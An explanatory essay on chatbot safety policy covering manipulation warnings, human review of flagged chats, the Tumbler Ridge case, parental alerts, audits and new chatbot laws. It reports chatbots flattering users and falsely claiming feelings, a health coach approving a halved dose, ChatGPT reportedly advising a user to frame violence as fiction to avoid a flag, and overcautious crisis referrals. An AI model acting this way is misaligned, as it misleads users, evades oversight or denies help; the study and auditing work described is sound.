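In the AI Watchdog experiment, the most effective warning changed decisions without making people flag more messages or report more manipulation afterwards. This may be because flagging took effort and served no purpose for participants, particularly once the warning had appeared. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a brief warning interrupts automatic acceptance without requiring much thought, while having to respond uses up attention. They didn't measure attention, so this is a guess. With 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small rise in awareness.

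People can also notice a tactic and follow the advice anyway. Participants flagged 14% of messages in which the chatbot claimed human feelings or memories, the highest rate for any tactic, but still followed 73% of the suggestions in them. They flagged only 4% of messages that used flattery and followed 77% of the suggestions in those, the highest compliance for any tactic. A bakery may be good even if the chatbot falsely claims to remember its smell, so a warning would probably help more if it gave the user something to check, such as a hotel's rating.

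In the DISARM experiment, awareness and resistance rose together, but unevenly. Warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot more than they reduced their intention to follow its advice. The researchers also report that 40.5% of user messages offered no resistance, and conclude that awareness didn't always lead to pushback. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes messages sent before the first warning, when people couldn't be expected to resist something they hadn't yet been told about. Conversations averaged about eight user messages, and these early messages make up more than a third of the total.

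Only 4.6% of messages challenged the chatbot's motives, while 28.4% disputed its arguments. People who disputed its arguments moved slightly less towards its view, though this may be because stubborn people argue more. A company should therefore judge a warning by what people believe or do afterwards, rather than by how many can name the tactic.

If a deployer's own monitor flags a reply as manipulative or unsafe with high confidence, the deployer should change the reply before anyone reads it. Warnings make more sense for doubtful cases and for independent tools that can't alter the chatbot. The risk with independent tools is that one able to steer people away from one company's advice could also steer them towards another's.

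### Whether guardrails abandon or patronise people

Critics argue that guardrails give people in distress a phone number when they need a conversation, and treat adults like children. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly agreed in October 2025, writing that caution over mental health had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. The audit of Ash also supports part of the objection. Clinicians rejected most of the September conversations that a model had flagged as missed cases, so closing all those chats would mostly have cut off people the clinicians didn't consider at risk.

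There is also evidence that a chatbot can be careful and still keep talking with the user. Clinicians preferred GPT-5's replies to GPT-4o's, although they often disagreed about individual answers. OpenAI's answer to the man frightened by aircraft contradicts him and then invites him to keep talking. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. But the requests were invented, and the figure counts only refusals, so it would not include a reply that lectured a grieving user.

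The objection is therefore strong against closing a chat, banning a subject or answering every sad message with a helpline, but much weaker against correcting the health coach. The woman remains free to halve her tablets, and respecting that choice doesn't require telling her it is safe. If she understands the risk and still wants to cut down, the coach can help her prepare what to say to her doctor.

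A company can look for over-restriction the same way it looks for missed danger, by sampling conversations in which a guardrail acted. Clinicians and people who have been through a crisis could judge whether the response fitted the message. If many users close the app soon after a crisis banner appears, the company should ask those who have agreed to surveys whether they contacted someone or gave up.

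## Deciding when a person must review, notify or report

When the health coach drafts a reply approving half a dose, software can replace it before anyone reads it. When a user seems likely to hurt themselves or someone else, a person needs to review the alarm, because a better reply may not prevent the harm. The reviewer usually has only a chat log and may not know the user's real name. Someone may die if the reviewer dismisses a real threat, but a needless report can send police to the home of a user who was only writing a novel.

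### From the alarm to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how trained staff read each flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, act on a breach of the rules, for instance by banning the account, or pass the case on for closer review. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, which the post doesn't list. If the investigators see an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. For users who may harm themselves, the post describes helplines, advice to seek emergency help and alerts to parents, but it doesn't mention the police.

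OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. More context improves their judgements but exposes more private material. To limit that exposure, a deployer could open the record in steps. The reviewer would start with the flagged conversation, read earlier chats only if serious harm still seemed possible, and see the user's name and address only after deciding to notify someone. Most users flagged by mistake would then stay anonymous.

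The table gives one workable scheme for what happens next. The times are suggestions, not legal standards.

| What the reviewer finds | Whom to tell | How soon | What to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice that the user may be following | The user | Within an hour | A correction and whom to ring |
| An adult in serious distress | A contact the user has chosen | Within an hour | That self-harm came up, and how to help |
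| A teenager in serious distress | A parent, unless the teenager seems unsafe with them | Within an hour | The same |
| Someone about to attempt suicide | An emergency service | Within minutes | Location and immediate danger |
| A credible threat to others | The police | Minutes or hours, depending on the threat | The threat, with both sides of the exchange |

Companies may forget that the user can be the person who most needs to be notified. If a reviewer finds on Tuesday that the coach approved half a dose on Monday, the woman needs a correction straight away.

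Emergency services need a street address, but a company may have only the user's email address and rough location. So the chatbot should keep urging the user to call for help while the reviewer works.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school and one was an educational assistant there. Twenty-seven people were injured, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT about eight months before the shooting.

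O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but told nobody, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave the details to the police.

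The letter doesn't mention disagreement among the staff. OpenAI confirmed to CP24, in *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, that it had considered a referral and decided against it. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that some employees urged the company to alert Canadian police. Infobae reports that plaintiffs in the lawsuits claim two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities. British Columbia alleges that the company's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to do so, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. It seems fairly clear that there was a debate, but the claims about who overruled whom are still allegations.

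The reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June 2025, since the attack came eight months later. The test was weak because it gave them few options besides banning the account when a threat was credible but not imminent. The ban also stopped OpenAI from watching how her conversations developed, unless it recognised her when she came back.

Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports British Columbia's claim in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, could have prevented the killings. This is uncertain, because the authorities already knew of Van Rootselaar. CP24 reports that they had been in contact with her several times and that she had been apprehended under the Mental Health Act more than once. Seeing the chats might have led officers who already knew her to act, or it might have made little difference.

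In November, OpenAI's lawyers said that her use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If so, a monitor looking for rising use or the school's name would have found nothing. But Global News, citing the magazine Mother Jones, reports that OpenAI had banned her first account after she discussed attacking a famous shopping mall, and that on her second account ChatGPT advised her to present violence as fiction to avoid another flag.

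OpenAI has since loosened its test. Its criteria now allow for users who never mention a target, a means or a time, and O'Leary writes that if the company discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer it. She says OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so some of this work may predate the attack. A company that loosens its test should immediately apply the new version to cases it recently rejected. By September, OpenAI had undertaken a review of past cases, according to a statement from the AI minister's office reported in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

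### What Canada has done since

The same statement said that OpenAI was now in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, as the company had promised in February. It added that calling the company's measures sufficient would be "premature", and that the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing them.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June into how ChatGPT used personal information, including whether its replies could influence behaviour. The office ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

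The public may soon be able to check some of the claims about the chats. On 3 December, the US judge handling the lawsuits rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she ordered the complaints made public by 8 December, with only instructions for making weapons and one name redacted. On 17 December, she was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia. British Columbia's government changed in November, and the outgoing attorney general has asked her successors to confirm that they will continue the province's suit, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

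In June, the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that the bill leaves key details to later regulations. Its effect on police referrals may therefore remain unclear for some time.

### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users nominate one other adult for it to notify. The nominee has a week to accept, and either person can end the arrangement at any time (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

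If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, and OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief email, text message or in-app notification. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and links to expert advice, but includes no chat details or transcript.

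Notifying a contact with the user's consent is much easier to defend than an unexpected call to the police. Warning the user first also gives them a chance to speak to the contact themselves, which may help more than the company's message. But the user can respond by removing the contact. A company could delay removals until any review in progress is finished, provided that it explained this when the user signed up.

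OpenAI doesn't say how often it meets the one-hour target. An hour may be acceptable for someone who has been getting worse for weeks, but it is too slow for someone who is about to act. The notice, like OpenAI's safety summaries, would probably miss a case such as Bowen Wan's, and some of the loneliest users will have nobody to nominate.

### Alerts to parents

Teenagers have less say in who receives an alert about them. A parent can link their account to a teenager's but can't read the teenager's conversations. If OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the parent may get an email, text or push notification with only the information needed to support the teenager's safety.

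Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI is working on alerts for temporary pauses too. According to the judge's order, Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor. Such an alert might have reached her family in June 2025 if it had existed and they had linked their accounts.

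These alerts cover only the linked account, so a parent may not receive one when a teenager in serious danger is using another chatbot or a second account.

### What the published numbers show

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It has over 900 million weekly users, so that is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no figure for an earlier quarter. Readers therefore can't tell from the total whether the company refers too many people or too few.

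OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He denies guilt, and spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators couldn't see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction. The referral may have saved a child, but the arrest alone doesn't prove that it did.

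OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page also lists 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, which are easy to mistake for referrals. Government agencies initiated these requests, whereas a referral is when OpenAI contacts the authorities.

OpenAI's announcements give no false-alarm rate for police referrals, parental alerts or Trusted Contact. The company has promised a safety report in early 2027 but, according to Rijo, has not listed the measures it will include. A useful report would include the number of referrals that led police to find a real danger. Suppose a strict test produces 200 referrals, of which 60 involve real danger, and a looser test produces 600, of which 90 do. The looser test finds 30 more cases of real danger but also sends police 370 more false alarms, about 12 for each extra real case. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on whether police respond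 with a phone call or a forced entry.

### Whether companies should have a duty to warn

In many places, a therapist who learns of a credible threat has a legal duty to warn the potential victim. Some of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want a US court to apply a similar duty to OpenAI. The company replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* quotes two law professors who see problems with the comparison. Bryan Choi says current law doesn't recognise the same "special relationship" between a chatbot and its user. Chinmayi Sharma points out that therapists have training in assessing threats and answer to a professional body.

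The comparison with therapists is weaker on skill than on knowledge. A reviewer reading a log can't ask another question or watch the person's face, as a therapist can, but the company may have months of messages, far more than a therapist hears in an hour a week. Giansante also compares chatbot companies with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing. She argues that companies that set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong will tend to do nothing.

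The civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes objects that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. A law could avoid some of this problem by covering only threats that a company's staff have already read, but that might encourage companies to read less. Heavy penalties could have the opposite effect. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that unclear duties, with fines of up to 3% of global revenue, would give companies strong reasons to protect themselves at their users' expense.

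Over-reporting would affect some people more than others. Sharma warns that biased monitoring tools could flag members of minority groups more often. A police visit can be dangerous for someone who is confused or frightened, even if the officers mean well. Users may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them, and those with violent or suicidal thoughts have the most reason to stop.

A narrow duty seems defensible, requiring the company to tell someone who can act when a trained reviewer has read a threat to other people and judged it credible and serious. "Imminent" would not have to mean tomorrow, and the duty would not cover every angry or morbid message. Users should know the rule before they start talking. Giansante reports that OpenAI and the Canadian government discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Outside experts would have less reason than the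 company to avoid trouble or publicity, but more people would read private chats.

### Three invented cases

A man tells the health coach that he will kill his former manager on Friday. He names her, describes her routine and says he has everything he needs. This would meet even OpenAI's old test. The reviewer should ring the police at once and give them the threat, the manager's name, the man's contact details and both sides of the relevant exchange. His months of questions about diabetes can stay private. Unlike with Trusted Contact, the chatbot should not warn him first, because that could put the manager in more danger. The company should also ask the police before banning him, since a ban could alert him or prompt him to act sooner.

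Suppose a woman has spent three weeks writing a novel in which a boy plans to attack his school, and the monitor flags a violent chapter. The reviewer finds an invented town, several other characters and a long discussion of the ending. The reviewer has no reason to ban her or contact the police, and can add a note to the file so that the next chapter doesn't raise the same alarm. But the reviewer shouldn't dismiss a case just because the user calls it fiction, given what ChatGPT reportedly told Van Rootselaar. If the story named a real school, or the user asked outside the story what would work in reality, a second reviewer should read the earlier chats. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, similarly argues in the TechCentral.ie article that only patterns across several sessions can reveal a credible threat.

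A 15-year-old boy tells a chatbot that he wants to die and that his father, who has linked an account to his, hits him and would be furious if he found out. The usual alert to the father could expose the boy to violence, and OpenAI's April post mentions no exception for an unsafe home. The reviewer should hold the alert while the chatbot asks whether he is safe now and which other adult he trusts. If he might act tonight, the company should call an emergency service and pass on what he said about his father, so that the crew knows the risk of leaving him in his father's care. If the danger is less immediate, a child protection service may be the right place to report it, depending on local law.

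The reviewer can't check whether the boy is telling the truth. But withholding the alert from a safe father does little harm if another adult or service is already helping, while sending it to a violent father could do serious harm. If the boy feared only a telling-off, his parents should receive the alert, though he could have a few minutes to tell them himself if he is in no immediate danger.

### Training reviewers and keeping records

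OpenAI says it trains reviewers on its policies, limits their access to user information and requires confidentiality. The April post doesn't say how much training they receive or how long the company keeps their decisions. A deployer could have new reviewers practise on past cases with known outcomes, including fiction, jokes, slang and threats in other languages. It could then check how often the reviewers agree. Reviewers also need to know which emergency and child protection services operate where the user lives.

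Even trained reviewers will disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians did when they rated chatbot replies. Two people should therefore assess a possible police referral independently, unless waiting for the second assessment would be dangerous. If they disagree, a named person with experience of assessing threats should decide, and a reviewer who thinks that decision is wrong should be able to appeal to someone else. OpenAI's Brian Fishman told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make these judgements, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, a weak source that misdates the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Lawyers can advise on what the company may disclose, but they also have to protect the company, so they shouldn't decide alone.

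The record should show when the alarm came, what each reviewer read and recommended, which version of the criteria applied, who made the decision and why. If the company notified anyone, it should keep an exact copy of what it sent. It should also ask the police or the contact what happened afterwards, because it can't estimate its false-alarm rate otherwise. People who lose an account should be able to appeal, as OpenAI allows, and someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal.

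Privacy is a reason to delete these records quickly, but a company can't re-examine a case it has deleted. Under a 90-day limit, the record of Van Rootselaar's June 2025 review would have been deleted months before the attack. A reasonable compromise would be to delete within weeks the alarms that reviewers dismissed at first reading, and to keep the few that reached a full investigation for a year or two, with a log of everyone who opens them.

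## Auditing from outside and meeting legal duties

OpenAI will choose which figures go into the safety report it has promised for early 2027. Readers can't check those figures unless someone outside the company has seen the data behind them, and laws are only beginning to require such outside access.

### What each level of access can establish

Suppose an outside auditor wants to know whether the health coach encourages people to change their blood pressure tablets. Anyone can open an account, pose as a patient and ask. This could show that the coach gives the dangerous reply, but not how many real patients receive it or why.

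| Access | What an outsider can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How the finished app treats invented users, including its alerts and goodbyes | How often real users meet the fault, and its cause |
| Model interface | Whether the fault persists over hundreds of runs or with another system prompt | The app's own prompt, filters, memory and screens |
| Aggregate monitor data | How often the monitor raises flags, and whether the rate is rising | Whether the flags are right, and what the monitor misses |
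| Sampled logs | What the chatbot wrote to real users, and how accurate the monitor is | What users did next, and why the company acted as it did |
| Internal documents obtained in court | What the company knew, and which warnings it overruled | Anything that staff didn't write down or lawyers didn't request |

Auditors with more privileged access still need the simpler kinds. An auditor who reads only internal documents may find an excellent policy on referring dizzy users to a doctor and never learn that the coach doesn't follow it. De Freitas's team needed only ordinary accounts to find manipulative farewells. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, though, only internal documents or testimony are likely to show who decided against calling the police.

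Access to the model interface is the easiest kind for outside auditors to overrate, because ChatGPT has behaved very differently through that interface than in the app. Monitoring data can also mislead auditors unless the company supplies the classifier's error rates and the number of conversations they are based on.

### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in early October, illustrates what test accounts can and can't show. The organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute ran a set of prompts on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, before OpenAI launched the teen version on 18 August, and ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September. Across more than 4,000 prompts, it found enough faults to rate ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

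The main comparison used 390 messages about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that replies to 201 of them should include a crisis resource, and testers recorded what each of those replies contained.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
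| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance in a set of this size. The loss of questions is unlikely to be chance, and it may matter more, because a chatbot that never asks whether a teenager is safe will often not find out. The averages also hide large differences between topics. After the launch, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for drugs and alcohol.

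ChatGPT also consistently refused sexual role play and generally didn't supply methods of self-harm, and clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. Its poor rating comes largely from a strict pass mark. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear crisis disclosures, because missing one can be fatal. ChatGPT fell short on three of five severe harms. That standard is reasonable, but scoring each reply separately may count a chatbot as failing when it gave a crisis line number two messages earlier. The standard also doesn't discourage needless referrals, and ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't call for one.

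The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not explain the differences. It also didn't measure how well its raters agreed.

### The dispute over parental alerts

Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts, then played four invented teenagers who wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. In the longer round of tests, two accounts on which testers had discussed such subjects for weeks triggered four alerts in total, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure. The institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

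OpenAI offers another explanation. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and in Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* it says most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. It also says a technical problem may have delayed messages. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports the institute's reply that OpenAI had confirmed before the tests that the teen features were fully launched. But a launched feature can still be inactive on a newly linked account. The institute's own report also says that alerts about eating disorders went live only on 10 September.

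The institute checked its records and found that some of the accounts with no alerts had been linked for more than three hours. OpenAI's delay can't explain those, but the institute doesn't say how many there were. The institute's own explanation is also uncertain, because the accounts that produced alerts had more history but had also been linked for longer. To separate the two explanations, testers could link new accounts, wait two days, give some a history of homework questions and others a history of sensitive chats, and then send the same explicit message from all of them.

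Whichever side is right, parents were misinformed about how the feature worked, because OpenAI mentioned the three-hour delay on its help page only after the institute's review. A mother who linked the accounts one evening because she was frightened for her son would have received no alerts until late that night, and would have had no reason to suspect they were delayed.

OpenAI could largely settle the matter by releasing, for each test account, when the link became active, how the classifier scored the messages, what the human reviewer decided and when any alert went out. Its head of youth and families told Engadget that employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent. The lack of an alert could therefore mean that the classifier missed the danger, that a reviewer recognised a test and dismissed it, or that the alert never left the system. Each fault needs a different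 repair, but outside testers can't determine which one occurred from a test account alone.

### An audit sequence

An auditor with more access than Common Sense Media had could work through the following steps.

| Step | Evidence to demand | Sign of an empty audit |
|---|---|---|
| Define the product | Version of the app and model, every system prompt, users' ages and languages | The auditor tested the bare model or last year's version |
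| Fix the criteria | The codebook and pass marks, dated before the tests | The company set the pass marks after seeing the results |
| Test the app | Full transcripts, number of runs, how the auditor opened the accounts | The company knew which accounts were the auditor's |
| Check the monitor | Error counts, who labelled the true cases, a sample of unflagged conversations | Nobody looked for missed cases |
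| Read real logs | The auditor's own sampling rule and a count of records the company withheld | The company picked the conversations |
| Follow alarms to the end | Times, reviewers' decisions and copies of notices for a random set of alarms | The report describes procedures but traces no case |
| Examine releases | Test results, staff objections and usage data for each recent launch | The company chose which launches to discuss |
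| Publish and retest | Failures with their numbers, the company's reply, the date of the next test | A certificate without figures |

The order matters because each step limits what the company can adjust later. If the auditor reads the logs before settling the criteria, for instance, both sides will be tempted to define harmful conduct to suit what they have already seen. An audit also gives little protection if the product has since changed, as happened after the trial of the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa.

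Tracing alarms through to a recorded decision is probably the step that companies would find hardest to fake, because a written policy can't explain away missing decisions. Suppose the auditor picks 50 of the health coach's alarms at random and finds that 12 (24%) have no recorded decision. Even allowing for chance, the share among all the coach's alarms is unlikely to be below about 13%.

An audit can still be useful when the company being audited pays for it. Common Sense Media's institute takes money from the makers of some products it tests, and Engadget reports that the OpenAI Foundation is among its funders, yet the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating. It shows companies its findings before publication and considers factual corrections, but the companies can't approve or edit the text. An auditor who needs the client's permission to publish is much less independent, whoever pays.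 California has started to regulate auditors. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, one new law creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and another creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence.

### California's companion-chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition depends on what a product can do, not how the company advertises it, so it could include ChatGPT or a friendly health-coaching chatbot as well as companion apps. Bots used only for customer service are exempt.

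An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it keeps a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must say that it isn't. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

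From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. That number is hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in danger, that the company's monitor has improved, or that its chatbot has started showing a hotline to people who only mention ADHD.

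According to a legislative analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required regular independent audits, as well as counts of how often companies detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Legislators dropped all of these requirements, although the public could have learned much more about a chatbot's conduct from how often it raised suicide unprompted than from the number of hotline notices.

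A second law, signed on 10 September 2026, brought back audits. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and that OpenAI publicly supported it. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), covers only users under 18 but sets much more extensive limits on what a chatbot may write. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be sentient, expressing romantic interest, flattering a child excessively, discouraging breaks, or discouraging the child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern. Many of these behaviours match labels in researchers' codebooks. Unless a parent changes the settings, operators must also turn off long-term memory (with some exceptions from age 16) and limit sessions to one hour and daily use to two.

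If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a helpline. It may alert the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, as it could if the parent is violent. Once it has alerted a parent, or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years, even if the company's own policy is to delete them sooner.

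Under the California law described in National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), operators must assess the risks of a new or substantially changed chatbot before releasing it, starting on 1 July 2027. They must also have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before the public launch if that is later, and every two years after that. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could therefore cost an operator up to $50 million. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm.

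These audits could still be hard for outsiders to judge. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury, which should discourage making up results. But the public will see only a high-level summary, and the attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Most signs of a superficial audit would appear only in the full report.

Adam's Law also seems to leave a temporary gap in the protections for known minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes the older law's duties towards them, including the three-hour reminder, but most of the replacement duties don't apply until July. Deployers would be wise to keep the old protections in place until then.

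### New York, the European Union and China

New York's AI companion law has applied since November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users, adults as well as children, that the chatbot isn't human, both at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Unlike in California, operators don't have to file annual figures.

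The EU's AI Act contains a broader ban with a higher threshold. Article 5 prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Distortion can count even if it is an effect of the system rather than its objective, although it is arguable whether "purposefully" covers manipulative techniques that a model learned in training. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It includes no routine reporting duty, so a deployer needs its own records to show that it looked for manipulation and acted on what it found.

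China's rules on human-like services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to watch for extreme emotions and dependence, remind users to pause after two hours, and let them leave freely. It would also have required a person to take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide, and large services to submit security assessments. A company operating in China should check its product against the final text, since the draft isn't binding.

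The best-known enforcement actions have relied on older laws. In 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million under privacy rules. American states have mostly used consumer protection law.

None of the chatbot-specific rules in California, New York or the EU clearly covers the coach's advice to halve the tablets. The woman is an adult, she isn't suicidal, and the advice was wrong rather than manipulative. Adam's Law would require reasonable measures to stop an ordinary chatbot from trying to treat a child's illness, but there is no equivalent for an adult like her.

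### Letters, inquiries and state lawsuits

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children, and how they make money from engagement. The commission can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can also use them to obtain internal material that outside testers never see, although the public may get only a summary.

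ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes a letter that 42 attorneys general sent in December 2025 to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Character.AI and Replika. The attorneys general wrote that "sycophantic and delusional" replies could distort users' sense of reality, cited at least six deaths in which chatbots allegedly played a part, and demanded safeguards and more rigorous tests. A company that received the letter would find it harder to claim later that it hadn't known of the danger, though the letter didn't impose new duties.

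In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the suit also names Sam Altman, and that Florida's attorney general had earlier opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies any connection.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with lawsuits against OpenAI in October, about a week after Common Sense Media's report. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves, while OpenAI tells the public that it is safe. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they have shared with it, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant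 OpenAI*. No court has ruled on these claims.

The Free Press Journal reports that all the states suing OpenAI want to stop it from developing self-improving models until it can show they are safe, but TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* attributes this demand to Arkansas alone. Both report that the states are seeking financial penalties and changes to the product.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Arab News notes that all the allegations may date from before the teen version appeared in August. That timing would affect what changes a court should order now, but it would not excuse earlier conduct. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous, and Common Sense Media's mixed results partly support them.

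A family that sues has to show that the chatbot contributed to a particular death, but a state that accuses a company of deception under consumer protection law can compare what the company promised with what the product did. Outside tests are well suited to this comparison. The institute's director, Tom Siegel, makes much the same one in Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026), where he says that the product falls short of OpenAI's own claims. A deployer can reduce the risk of a deception claim by promising only what it has measured. "We alert parents to signs of crisis" is a much riskier promise than a statement of which signs trigger an alert, how long it usually takes and how many cases the system misses.

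### Whether it helps to tell people they are talking to a machine

Critics argue that disclosure rules don't address the main problem, because most people who use a chatbot already know what it is. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this criticism, since labelling a flattering reply as AI-generated didn't noticeably weaken its effect.

A notice that the chatbot isn't human also doesn't address the most dangerous beliefs. Someone can believe a chatbot is conscious without mistaking it for a person, as the users in Moore and colleagues' study did, so the notice in California's 2025 law would not contradict that belief. Adam's Law addresses it more directly by requiring measures against claims of sentience, though only for children.

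Reminders are also easy to design badly. In nearly 2,000 prompts on the teen version of ChatGPT, Common Sense Media's testers saw two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of nearly 400 prompts spread over several chats. A company that counts the time in each chat separately may never remind some of its heaviest users. Whether counting this way would satisfy California's three-hour rule may depend on how a court reads "continuing" interactions.

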